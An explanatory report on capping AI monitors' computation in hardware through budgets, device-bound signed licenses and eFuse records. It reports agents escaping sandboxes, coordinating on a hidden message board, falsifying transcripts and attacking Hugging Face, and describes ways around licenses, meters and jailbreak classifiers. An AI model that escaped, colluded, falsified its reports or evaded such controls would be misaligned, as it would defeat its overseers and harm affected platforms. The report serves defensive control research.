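# Hardware-enforced compute limits on AI monitoring systems

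## What is limited, and why

An AI monitoring system, or monitor, is an AI system that watches the inputs, outputs, actions or workloads of other AI systems and reports or blocks them. The amount of computation its chips supply determines how much text it can read and how long it can reason about each piece. A hardware-enforced compute limit would cap that amount in the chips themselves, so that neither the monitor nor the people who run it could raise the cap by changing software.

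Monitors of this kind are already in use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they covered a significant majority of the company's internal coding-agent use before July 2026. They read chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

A smaller company might do the same with one monitor over a few hundred coding agents. The monitor runs on eight AI chips and pages a security engineer when a transcript looks wrong. An outside auditor wants assurance that the monitor will stay that size, and that in a year it won't also be reading staff email or running on unlisted machines.

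Three controls together could give that assurance. A compute budget, enforced by the chip, caps how much computation the monitor may use in a stated period. A bound identity ties the monitor to its listed machines through a secret key that never leaves them. Restricted provisioning keeps the monitor from gaining more chips, whether someone connects, rents or buys them.

The compute budget, bound identity and restricted provisioning are all needed, because removing any one leaves a way around the other two. Suppose each of the eight chips performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, so that together they can do about 7 × 10²⁰ in a day, and the monitoring job needs a tenth of that. Without a budget, the other nine tenths can be used for any other work on the machines the auditor approved. Without a bound identity, someone can copy the monitor and its permission to run onto a rack the company already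 owns for other purposes, where the copy can use the same budget again. Without restricted provisioning, someone can rent a ninth chip from a cloud company and do unmetered work on it, even if the budget and the key work perfectly on the other eight.

### The terms

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic used in AI. The graphics processing units (GPUs) used in data centers are one example. An ordinary processor handles varied and unpredictable instructions, whereas a GPU performs the same few operations on many numbers at once, and those operations make up most of the work of running a neural network. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one such operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The number of FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures its speed.

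Firmware is the software beneath the operating system that starts and controls a chip. Manufacturers can usually update it, so they can cheaply add a limit to existing chips, but an attacker might also be able to remove that limit. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that not one character has changed since.

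Secure boot uses signatures to control what a machine runs. Gloria Z (2026) describes the sequence in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. At power-on, code in read-only memory runs first and verifies the signature on the next piece of software before handing over control. Firmware then checks the program that loads the operating system in the same way.

A machine's security checks all depend on its root of trust, which consists of a hardware component and a secret key. Today AMD, Intel and Nvidia generate these keys and fuse them into their chips. As Gloria Z points out, anyone who obtains a key, or who can certify a new one, could in principle produce convincing reports about a chip without having the chip.

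Those reports are attestations, statements that a chip signs to report its identity, firmware and state. An outsider checks the signature and a fingerprint of the software the chip loaded. The outsider also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

A monitor's compute needs a cap even if attestation can prove which software the monitor runs. Gloria Z explains why using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that keeps code and data secret from the machine's owner and attests what runs there. An auditor who verifies one TEE learns about that one deployment, but the same machine can start a second TEE that runs something else. In a data center of 10,000 GPUs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, an unreported 1% would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine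 Intelligence Research Institute. A monitor's eight accelerators offer far less compute to misuse, but they could also run software the auditor hasn't verified.

### Why limit a monitor

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes a dilemma in using permissions to contain an AI agent, which needs broad privileges to be useful but could misuse them. The paper calls such an agent an insider threat. It discusses AI agents in general, but the description fits a monitor unusually well. A monitor has to see nearly everything the other agents do, including any passwords and source code in their transcripts, and it may have the power to stop them. If its goals turn out to differ from its owner's, it would use spare computation to pursue its own.

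An attacker could also manipulate a monitor through its inputs. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a useful comparison, although the agents involved were test subjects rather than monitors.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software, and it had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other. The sandboxes allowed access to one shared service, a package manager for installing software. On July 8, agents exploited an unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet, and they used its directory names as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging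 Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

Isolation between the evaluations failed. According to OpenAI, the board let agents pool work and computing power across them, and the group achieved things no single agent could have. A compute cap on each agent would not have capped the group's total.

The text the agents produced was also unreliable. METR found them researching how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsification. Agents also picked up goals from one another. One had reasoned that it shouldn't run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It is unknown whether such messages would sway a monitor that reads them all day, but it seems unwise to assume they wouldn't.

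The incident is good evidence that software isolation can fail against capable models, but it only weakly supports any particular replacement. It doesn't show that a hardware cap would have prevented the attack, because the agents got out through a software flaw, used credentials they found on the public internet, and ran on computation OpenAI had given them.

The operator could also misuse the monitor to watch people. Because a monitor is built to read text in bulk, it needs only a new input feed to read employees' messages. Gloria Z counts the loss of personal privacy under the guise of AI governance among the worst ways such governance could go wrong. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that governments could use hardware controls to increase surveillance. A compute budget leaves little room to watch people while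 also monitoring AI agents, but an operator willing to stop monitoring the agents can use the whole budget to watch people.

A monitor might also just malfunction. *Agent Contracts* (2026) opens with a system of four research agents, two of which kept asking each other for clarification, undetected, for eleven days. The system had no budget limit and no stop condition. An ordinary software limit would probably have stopped the loop, so the case is better evidence for having a budget than for enforcing it in hardware.

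### Why a limit could do harm

A monitor with too little computation misses behavior it is meant to catch, and the same incident supports this argument at least as strongly as it supports the other. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluations that went wrong. OpenAI says in its technical report that its current monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favorable, because it is the company's own reconstruction and OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to spot these behaviors. The company is now putting significantly more computation into monitoring, and it requires monitors on all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools.

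Reading agent transcripts is expensive. METR's three investigators used about $400,000 worth of model access on a dump of over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". This suggests that a monitoring budget set under normal conditions could fall far short during an incident, although the cost of an investigation after the fact is no guide to the running costs of live monitoring.

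Traffic on the message board peaked on July 11, just as the attack was getting started, so demand for monitoring was highest when it mattered most. Agents that reasoned more also tended to be more likely to join the board, so the longest transcripts, which a monitor short of compute would be most likely to skip, were often the ones worth reading. An agent that knew about its monitor's compute budget might write filler to exhaust it. Monitoring only actions and final outputs would save compute, but OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone.

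More computation would not have solved every problem. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious network scanning, and responders traced it to the evaluation and to agents using the package manager to post messages to each other. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

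Lowering a monitor's compute cap reduces the spare compute that a misaligned monitor could use on quiet days, but it also makes the monitor more likely to miss attacks. *From Craft to Kernel* (2026) proposes Arbiter-K, a control program for AI agents that addresses both concerns by giving each session a "reliability budget". This budget sets a maximum amount of compute for safety checks and a bound on the risk that remains. Arbiter-K picks a level of checking according to how critical an action is and how much budget is left. It does this in software, but a hardware budget for a monitor also needs both limits, because a ceiling in FLOP alone doesn't limit how much may go unwatched.

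### Why compute, and why below the software

Limits on a monitor could target its compute, its data or its algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the best target because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large AI clusters are hard to hide because they hold tens of thousands of chips and draw dozens of megawatts. Whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one job can't give the same capacity to another, whereas anyone can copy published data or code at almost no cost. Chips can also be counted and their speeds measured. A very concentrated supply chain, in which TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, reinforces these advantages.

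Sastry and colleagues' argument is about large-scale AI, and only part of it applies to a monitor. Excludability and quantifiability still apply, but detectability mostly does not. They cite about 10 kilowatts for a standard system of eight accelerators, which would not stand out in the power use of any office building. They also say that compute governance works less well on small deployments, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing from it.

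*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which analyzes the enforcement of international AI agreements, similarly finds that as the threshold for regulated computing falls, detecting hidden capacity becomes intractable, while stopping known facilities from breaking the rules and preventing uncontrolled acquisition of resources remain tractable. An auditor of the company with eight accelerators could therefore become quite confident about those eight, but much less confident that the company has no others.

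*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states may come to doubt chip monitoring so much that it stops being useful for verifying each other's conduct, even if nobody has subverted it. Their last resort would be to power the chips down and let inspectors confirm it. This has a greater drawback when the chips run an AI monitoring system, because that system's work stops too.

Ma and Forzani want the limit enforced below any layer the AI can reach, because an agent with system-level privileges runs in the same software stack as the rules meant to hold it and might rewrite them. They propose throttling (slowing the chip without switching it off) through circuits that expose no interface to software. In their threat model, neither the AI nor a human attacker can alter the chip itself. That assumption is reasonable for a monitor acting alone, but much less safe when the operator owns the building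 and has the tools to open the hardware.

A hardware limit also shouldn't be the only safeguard. OpenAI concluded from its incident that security must not depend on any single sandbox, network control or supporting service, and the same reasoning applies to a meter on a chip.

### How much of the literature is about monitors

No published work appears to propose capping a monitor's computation in hardware, so any case for doing so has to draw on proposals with other targets. O'Gara and colleagues say that hardware mechanisms should focus on frontier AI developers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a processor that would block any operation that took a training run past a compute threshold, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise proposes that chips halt training runs at a FLOP cap.

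The nearest work is *Resourced Authority* (2026), which gives deployed AI agents a metered compute budget in the form of a signed hardware license. It addresses agents in general rather than monitors, but a monitor is a deployed AI system, so the scheme should carry over. *From Craft to Kernel* budgets the checking itself, but only in software. Gloria Z covers attested monitoring and mentions limits on a chip's computation as one possibility among several.

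Compute caps borrowed from AI training have to be adapted for monitoring. A cap on a training run can be a single total because the run ends. A monitor runs for as long as there are agents to watch, so somebody has to choose and renew a cap per hour, day or month.

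## Choosing the unit and size of the budget

A limit on a monitor's computation needs a unit, an amount and a period. The unit comes first, because a chip can only enforce a limit on something it can count. *Resourced Authority* lists four candidate units for deployed AI agents (FLOP, tokens, running time and calls to outside tools) and points out that no chip can attest to "abstract compute". Clock cycles, joules and memory transfers are other possible units.

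Suppose the small company's monitor is a language model with 8 billion parameters that processes 1 billion tokens a day. Parameters are the numbers set during training, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the chip does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. A day's tokens take 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An accelerator with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice, and at that speed it would finish in 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours.

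### What each unit counts

The same day's reading looks like this in six units:

| Unit | One day's reading | What the unit misses | Can a chip meter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | Integer arithmetic | Yes, by counting operations |
| Clock cycles | 7 × 10¹³ | How much work each cycle does | Yes, easily |
| Joules | 5 × 10⁷ | Differences in efficiency between chips | Roughly, with power sensors |
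| Memory transfers | 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | Work on data already inside the chip | Yes, where the chip meets its memory |
| Tokens | 10⁹ | The size of the model | Only with the help of trusted software |
| Running time | 11 hours | How fast the chip works | Yes, with a secure clock |

The cycle count assumes 1.7 billion cycles a second, and the energy figure is based on one accelerator's share of the 10 kilowatts that a standard eight-accelerator system draws. The memory figure covers only the parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, and assumes the chip processes 8,000 tokens each time it fetches the parameters.

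The unit determines how an operator could get more work out of the same budget. Under a limit on running time or clock cycles, the operator could switch to 8-bit numbers, which many accelerators process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A limit in joules would loosen whenever the operator replaced its chips with more efficient ones. Under a token limit, the operator could install a model ten times larger and get ten times the computation. If the limit covered only floating-point operations, the operator could convert the model to integer arithmetic, which wouldn't count. Counting integer operations too would easily close that gap.

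Memory transfers are a poor guide to the amount of computation. When the monitor reads a transcript, the chip fetches the parameters once and applies them to thousands of tokens. When the monitor writes out its reasoning, the chip has to fetch all 16 gigabytes again for each token. With memory that delivers 3 terabytes a second, the monitor could write about 190 tokens a second on a single transcript, at less than 1% of the FLOP per second the chip reaches when reading. Writing a billion tokens this way would take 8,000 times the memory traffic of reading a billion, for the same FLOP. Chips narrow the gap by working on many transcripts at once, but a limit on memory transfers would still favor monitors that read a lot and reason little.

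*Resourced Authority* lists tokens among the units that hardware can meter, but hardware cannot count them without help from software. An accelerator's circuits process arrays of numbers, and nothing in the arithmetic marks where one token ends. Attested software would have to do the counting, so the limit would be only as trustworthy as that software.

FLOP, extended to include integer operations, is probably the best unit for the limit itself, because it tracks the work done whatever the chip's speed or the model's size. O'Gara and colleagues list the quantity of compute among the things future hardware could verifiably report. Running time would make a good backup limit, since a clock is much simpler to build and check than an operation counter. Tokens are still the natural unit for working out how much computation the monitor needs.

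### Sizing the budget

The figure of 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is a minimum, because the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token omits a term that depends on the length of the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule and notes this omission. A language model compares each token with the ones before it, so long transcripts take more compute per token. In a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, a common shape at this size, a 60,000-token transcript takes about twice the compute that the rule predicts. Coding agents can easily produce transcripts that long.

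Rereading could use far more compute. A monitor that checks an agent after each of 100 steps, starting from the beginning every time, reads the average step about 50 times. Saving the intermediate results of earlier checks avoids this, and Cunningham and colleagues rely on such caching to keep their monitor's compute use low.

Doubling the minimum for headroom gives a budget of 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, about 12% of what the company's eight accelerators could do at their sustained speed. The factor of two is arbitrary, and long transcripts alone could use up the headroom.

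If they don't, half the budget is free for other work. The operator, or a monitor with goals of its own, could use it to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, because the chip has to compute how to adjust each parameter as well as run the model. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, which is plenty to change how a model behaves, would therefore take 8 × 10⁹ × 6 × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 15% of one day's budget.

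The unused half of the available computation also adds up to about 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP over a year, enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 140 billion tokens. A daily limit would slow the training but not prevent it, because a training run can stop when the day's allowance is used up and resume the next day.

Reading people's messages takes much less compute than the monitor's existing work. If 500 employees each write 10,000 tokens a day, that is 5 million tokens, or half a percent of what the monitor already reads. A budget therefore leaves little room for watching people only if it barely exceeds what the existing work needs.

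A limit on size therefore caps how much other work a monitor can do, but it can't confine the monitor to monitoring. Some other control has to determine what work the chips do.

### What real monitors cost

Anthropic has published how much compute its Constitutional Classifiers use, which it built to run on live traffic. These monitors are language models that screen conversations with a chatbot and block harmful ones. They mainly target jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, especially those seeking help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

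In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the original classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier checked each prompt, and another checked the reply as the model wrote it. The guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In the paper's best-known result, outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused far more harmless requests.

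Cunningham and colleagues later found two ways around this design. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across harmless-looking pieces of text, or have the model reply in a code that made no sense without the prompt. A single classifier that read prompt and reply together was harder to fool but cost 50% more. They brought the cost down with a cheap first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier, and then replaced that stage with something cheaper still. They compared four systems:

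| System | Cost relative to separate classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

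A linear probe is a simple formula that scores the numbers a monitored model already computes as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 FLOP per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes 8 billion. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, their probe passed about 5.5% to the classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the whole system uses roughly 1% as much compute as running Claude Opus 4.

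The compute savings are large and convincing, but the evidence that the system that uses the least compute is also the most robust is much weaker. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at the rate for the two-classifier system they would have found only 1.7 on average. The improvement in refusals also depends on the comparison. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the separate classifiers in the table refused only 0.073%, and two of the other systems refused less than the final one.

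If a probe passed on 5.5% of tokens, the company's monitor in the example would read 55 million a day, which would take 37 minutes instead of 11 hours. But the probe has to run on the watched model's chips, outside the monitor's budget, and a company that rents its agents from another firm may not have access to the numbers the probe needs. During an attack, the share of suspicious traffic could also jump from 5.5% to nearly 100%, which would multiply the monitor's work by 18.

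Spotting questions about weapons is also a narrower task than monitoring coding agents for any kind of misbehavior, so Anthropic's percentages probably understate what the company would need.

### How much more the same budget will buy

Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation each year, so a fixed number of FLOP becomes more useful over time. The rate is uncertain. A team led by Anson Ho published the standard estimate in 2024, which is that the computation needed fell by a factor of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

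In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that better methods cut the training computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about 6 each year. They used results from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on one scale of ability. To separate the effect of computation from that of better methods, they looked at three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained with one method at several sizes. On average, ability rose by 0.168 units each time training computation grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Better methods added 0.297 units a year among leading models, which gives the central estimate of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Estimates from the individual families varied widely, from 4 and 5 for the older two to 20 for Llama 3.1. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

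The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a higher factor, 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025, by fitting a line through the models that were most efficient to train. That is probably too high for planning a monitor's budget, because developers may have tuned newer models to the tests. Reasoning models also get some of their ability from extra computation when they run, which the budget limits.

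In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found much slower progress at small scales. They removed improvements from small models to measure how much each one mattered, and used published estimates for those they hadn't tested. Together, these improvements explained a less than 100-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, while earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain. Most of the difference seems to come from changes that help more as computation grows, above all the switch to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. A 100-fold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year.

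This is somewhat reassuring about models that someone might train within the monitor's budget. It matters less for the monitor, because its developer probably trained it on a much larger cluster and the operator could install a better model next year.

These figures are for training, and the effect on running a monitor should be smaller. If developers keep the ratio of training text to parameters fixed, training computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. A sixfold fall in training computation then means that a model with 2.4 times fewer parameters can do the same job, with 2.4 times less computation per token. If that happens every year, the original budget would cover about 15 times as much text at the original quality after three years, or about 5 times as much with a threefold yearly fall. The conversion is rough because developers often train small models on more text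 than this assumes.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes from the same trend that anyone trying to detect dangerous training runs will have to watch a growing amount of computation. If a compute cap on a monitor is meant to hold the monitor's ability constant, the trend is an argument for lowering the cap over time.

### Stronger agents, and more of them

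Lowering the cap is a problem because the agents improve too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training computation of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and better methods have brought further gains. Ho and colleagues find that leading models gain 0.55 units of ability a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, while a model with fixed training computation would gain about 0.3. A monitor that improved only at the slower rate would fall behind by roughly that difference every two years. This estimate is a little pessimistic, because a limit on the computation used to run the monitor doesn't stop its developer from using more to train it.

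Traffic grows as well. If the company doubles the number of agents, the headroom in its budget is gone.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how much a gap in ability matters when a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. They had language models play four games between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it:

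- In *Mafia*, five villagers (the Guards) talk and vote to identify the one secret Mafia member, who eliminates a villager each night.
- In *Debate*, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard judges who is right.
- In *Backdoor Code*, the Houdini hides a flaw in a Python program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In *Wargames*, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays the company's monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

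Engels and colleagues used the results to give each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the difference between two ratings predicts each player's chance of winning. A player 400 points behind is expected to win 1 game in 11. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and fitted a line for each role in each game.

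Stronger models made better Guards in all four games, although the improvement in Backdoor Code was slight. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models did hardly any better as Houdinis. They improved as Houdinis in Backdoor Code, but only because more of their backdoors worked, and they were no better at getting a working backdoor past the Guard.

The success rates at a gap of 400 points come from a further calculation, which assumes that a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, until the chain reaches a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above that of the original Guard. Every step must succeed, so the calculation multiplies their probabilities of success. With the number of steps that works best for each game, the whole chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The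 Debate figure is close to no supervision, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

These percentages shouldn't go into a budget calculation, because they are projections from fitted lines and the games are much simpler than real monitoring. The Houdinis were only following instructions to deceive, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. But the results do suggest that reading everything isn't enough if the monitor is much weaker than the agents. The company's 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP could also run a model with 80 billion parameters over 200 million tokens, a fifth of the traffic. If a decent first stage picks out that fifth, the larger model might well be the better use of the budget.

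### Fixed, indexed or reset

A fixed budget is easiest for an auditor to check because the number never changes. But as agents improve and traffic grows, the monitor covers less of what it should, while any spare computation it has can do more.

An index would change the budget by formula. To hold the monitor's ability constant, the formula would have to lower the budget as methods improved. If methods improved sixfold a year, a budget of 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would shrink to about 5 × 10¹⁸ after one year, a third of what the existing monitor needs. Dividing by 2.4 instead would still leave too little. The company would have to replace its model every year to keep reading the same traffic. Estimates of the yearly improvement factor range from 1 to 60, so nobody could defend a particular rate.

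The formula could instead increase the budget as the agents produce more text. This would keep coverage steady and prevent agents from using up the monitor's budget with filler. But filler would then increase the budget, so anyone who could make the agents write more, possibly including the monitor, could give the monitor more computation.

With a periodic reset, someone reviews the amount every few months. *Resourced Authority* takes a similar approach for AI agents. Each license lasts for one period, and the amount can change between periods, up to a ceiling set by outside safety evaluations. A monitor's reviewer could look at how much traffic there was, how many transcripts the monitor skipped, and how many planted attacks it caught. A periodic reset seems the best of the three options because it doesn't require anyone to forecast algorithmic progress. But it depends on the reviewer's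 judgment, and a review every three months is too slow to help during an attack that lasts three days.

The refill interval is a separate choice. A monthly allowance of 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP would let the monitor use much more computation during an incident, but the eight accelerators could use it all in three and a half days and leave the agents unmonitored for the rest of the month. An hourly allowance of 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would prevent that, but it would also rule out any surge. A daily allowance with a separate emergency reserve is a reasonable compromise, as long as unused allowance expires so that the monitor can't accumulate enough over a few quiet weeks to make the daily limit ineffective.

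## Metering use with signed licenses

To hold a monitor to a compute budget, a chip has to receive the budget from a source it can verify and count its own use. Offline licensing is a proposed way to do both. The issuer (whoever holds the signing keys) sends a compute license, a small signed file that permits one chip to do a stated amount of work. The chip counts down as it runs and stops at zero until it gets another license. It needs no network connection between licenses, so the scheme also works on machines that are cut off from the internet.

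Two reports from January 2024 proposed offline licensing as a way to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working when its license ran out. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote one for the RAND Corporation. The other, *Secure, Governable Chips*, written by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, compares the licenses to the product keys that unlock proprietary software. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, then worked out a minimal version that a chipmaker could add to existing chips through a firmware update. All three works are about controlling who can use AI chips, not about AI monitoring systems, but a license works the same way whatever the chip is running.

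### What the chip does with a license

Petrie's license has four parts:

- The device ID names the one chip that may use the license.
- The license ID is a number that goes up with each new license.
- The allowance is the number of clock cycles the chip may run.
- The issuer's signature covers the other three parts.

The chip handles the license in this order:

1. Secure boot verifies the firmware, which contains the licensing program and the issuer's public key.
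2. The chip looks in its permanent memory for a license. It accepts one only if the device ID is its own, the license ID is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is a sensible number, and the signature matches the issuer's public key.
3. If it finds no such license, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If it finds one, it records the license ID as used and then adds the allowance to its meter.
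5. As the chip runs, it subtracts each clock cycle from the meter. At zero it halts and goes back to step 2.

In step 4, the chip makes the record before it raises the allowance. Otherwise, anyone who could block the record could use the same license again after a restart.

Petrie suggests storing several licenses at once so that the chip doesn't stop between them. This matters more for a monitor than for most software, because the agents may keep working while the monitor waits for its next license.

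*Resourced Authority* separates a slow loop, in which the issuer signs a license for the coming period, from a fast loop, in which the chip meters each use of the model without contacting anyone. The issuer therefore doesn't have to approve each transcript.

### Short licenses and scarce memory

Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, the chip would use them up in about 6.8 days of running.

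The record of used licenses has to survive a loss of power, and the owner must not be able to edit it. Ordinary flash memory survives a power loss but is usually easy to rewrite. An owner could copy its contents, use a license, and then restore the old copy, in which the license is still unused. Signing the record wouldn't prevent this, because the old copy has a valid signature too.

Petrie's more secure option is to record licenses in eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can blow but never restore. The difficulty is that a chip on sale today may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare, by Petrie's rough guess. If each license uses up one fuse and there are 100 left, licenses of 6.8 days will keep the chip running for 681 days, or just under two years. Other license lengths would give these results:

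| Running time per license | Allowance in clock cycles | Total running time from 100 fuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6.1 × 10¹² | 4 days |
| 1 day | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 days |
| 6.8 days | 10¹⁵ | 1.9 years |
| 30 days | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 8.2 years |

O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI accelerator stays in use for about three years. Weekly licenses would use about 160 fuses over that time, and some chips might not have that many.

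Restarts make the shortage worse because, in Petrie's design, the chip loses whatever is left on its meter when the power goes off. Each restart therefore uses up a new license and another fuse. If the company restarts its machines every week to install updates, a 30-day license lasts a week, and 100 fuses last less than two years. An attacker who could force the monitor's chips to restart 100 times could disable them permanently.

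The chip could save its remaining allowance instead. O'Gara and colleagues describe a meter that copies its value to flash memory about once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge for one last copy if the power fails. Flash is too slow to record every operation and wears out if the chip writes to it too often. The flash memory would also need protection against the same copy-and-restore trick.

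Longer licenses use fewer fuses but give the issuer less control, because the issuer can't cancel a license the chip has already accepted. If the issuer sends a 30-day license and then learns that the company is using its monitor to read staff email, it can only refuse to send the next license. The daily allowance that seemed the best fit for the example company would give much better control, but 100 fuses would last only a little over three months.

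A newly designed chip can avoid this problem. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calculates that about 2,000 one-time bits would be enough for daily licenses over five years. That is a tiny amount of memory, but a chipmaker has to include it in the chip's design.

### Asking for authorization at each start

For chips without suitable memory, Petrie offers an alternative that needs no record of past licenses. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a fresh random number. The owner passes the request to the issuer, who signs it and sends it back. The chip checks the reply and runs for a set number of operations before it needs a new one. As in attestation, the random number keeps anyone from reusing an old reply.

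The issuer now has to be available whenever the monitor restarts. If the power fails during an attack, the agents might restart before the monitor does. Petrie suggests that a server could sign requests from approved chips immediately, which would keep the delay short but give attackers an obvious target. The 2025 design also uses fresh requests, and Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backup routes. Those backups help only while the chip still has some licensed use left, and a chip that has just restarted has none.

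Requests also have to leave the machine. In the 2025 design they are about 10 kilobytes, and Petrie notes that data centers cut off from outside networks may worry about leaks. The same concern applies to monitors, because 10 kilobytes is enough to hold passwords a monitor might have read in a transcript.

Fresh requests still look better than fuses for the company with eight accelerators, because its machines probably have a network connection already, and recording daily licenses in fuses would use up a chip's spare fuses within months. Longer licenses recorded in fuses would be more practical for an isolated site.

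### Ways around the license

Someone could avoid the limit by installing old firmware, which secure boot would accept because the manufacturer also signed the versions it released before licensing existed. Rollback protection defends against this by permanently recording the oldest version the chip will accept, a minimum that can be raised but never lowered. Petrie wants the chip to include this minimum in its attestation reports so that the issuer can check that the owner has raised it. The licensing firmware needs the same protection. If one release has a flaw, a chip can go on running it until someone raises the minimum version, so every fix has to come with a higher minimum.

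Device IDs stop the owner from using one license on many chips, as long as the IDs are hard to change. A chip without one could generate a random ID and keep it in secure memory. The owner must be able to read the ID to request a license, but reading it doesn't help anyone copy the license to another chip. Because each license works on only one chip, the example company needs eight licenses a day rather than one, and the issuer can't give the monitor a single total to divide among its chips as the work requires. If a chip fails, its unused allowance is lost.

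False meter readings are harder to prevent. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the user can reset the performance counters in current chips, which makes them a poor basis for a meter. Even a meter that the user can't reset might undercount if someone interferes with its wiring. Petrie would compare several readings, such as those of the different clocks on a chip, and throw away the remaining allowance if they disagree. This is a reasonable penalty for a smuggled chip, but on a monitor, a faulty sensor would trigger the same penalty as tampering and leave the agents unwatched. It would probably be better to warn the auditor first, unless the disagreement is large.

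An accurate meter is also useless if the chip seldom checks it. Petrie suggests tying the check to an operation that the chip has to perform often and that an attacker can't easily disable.

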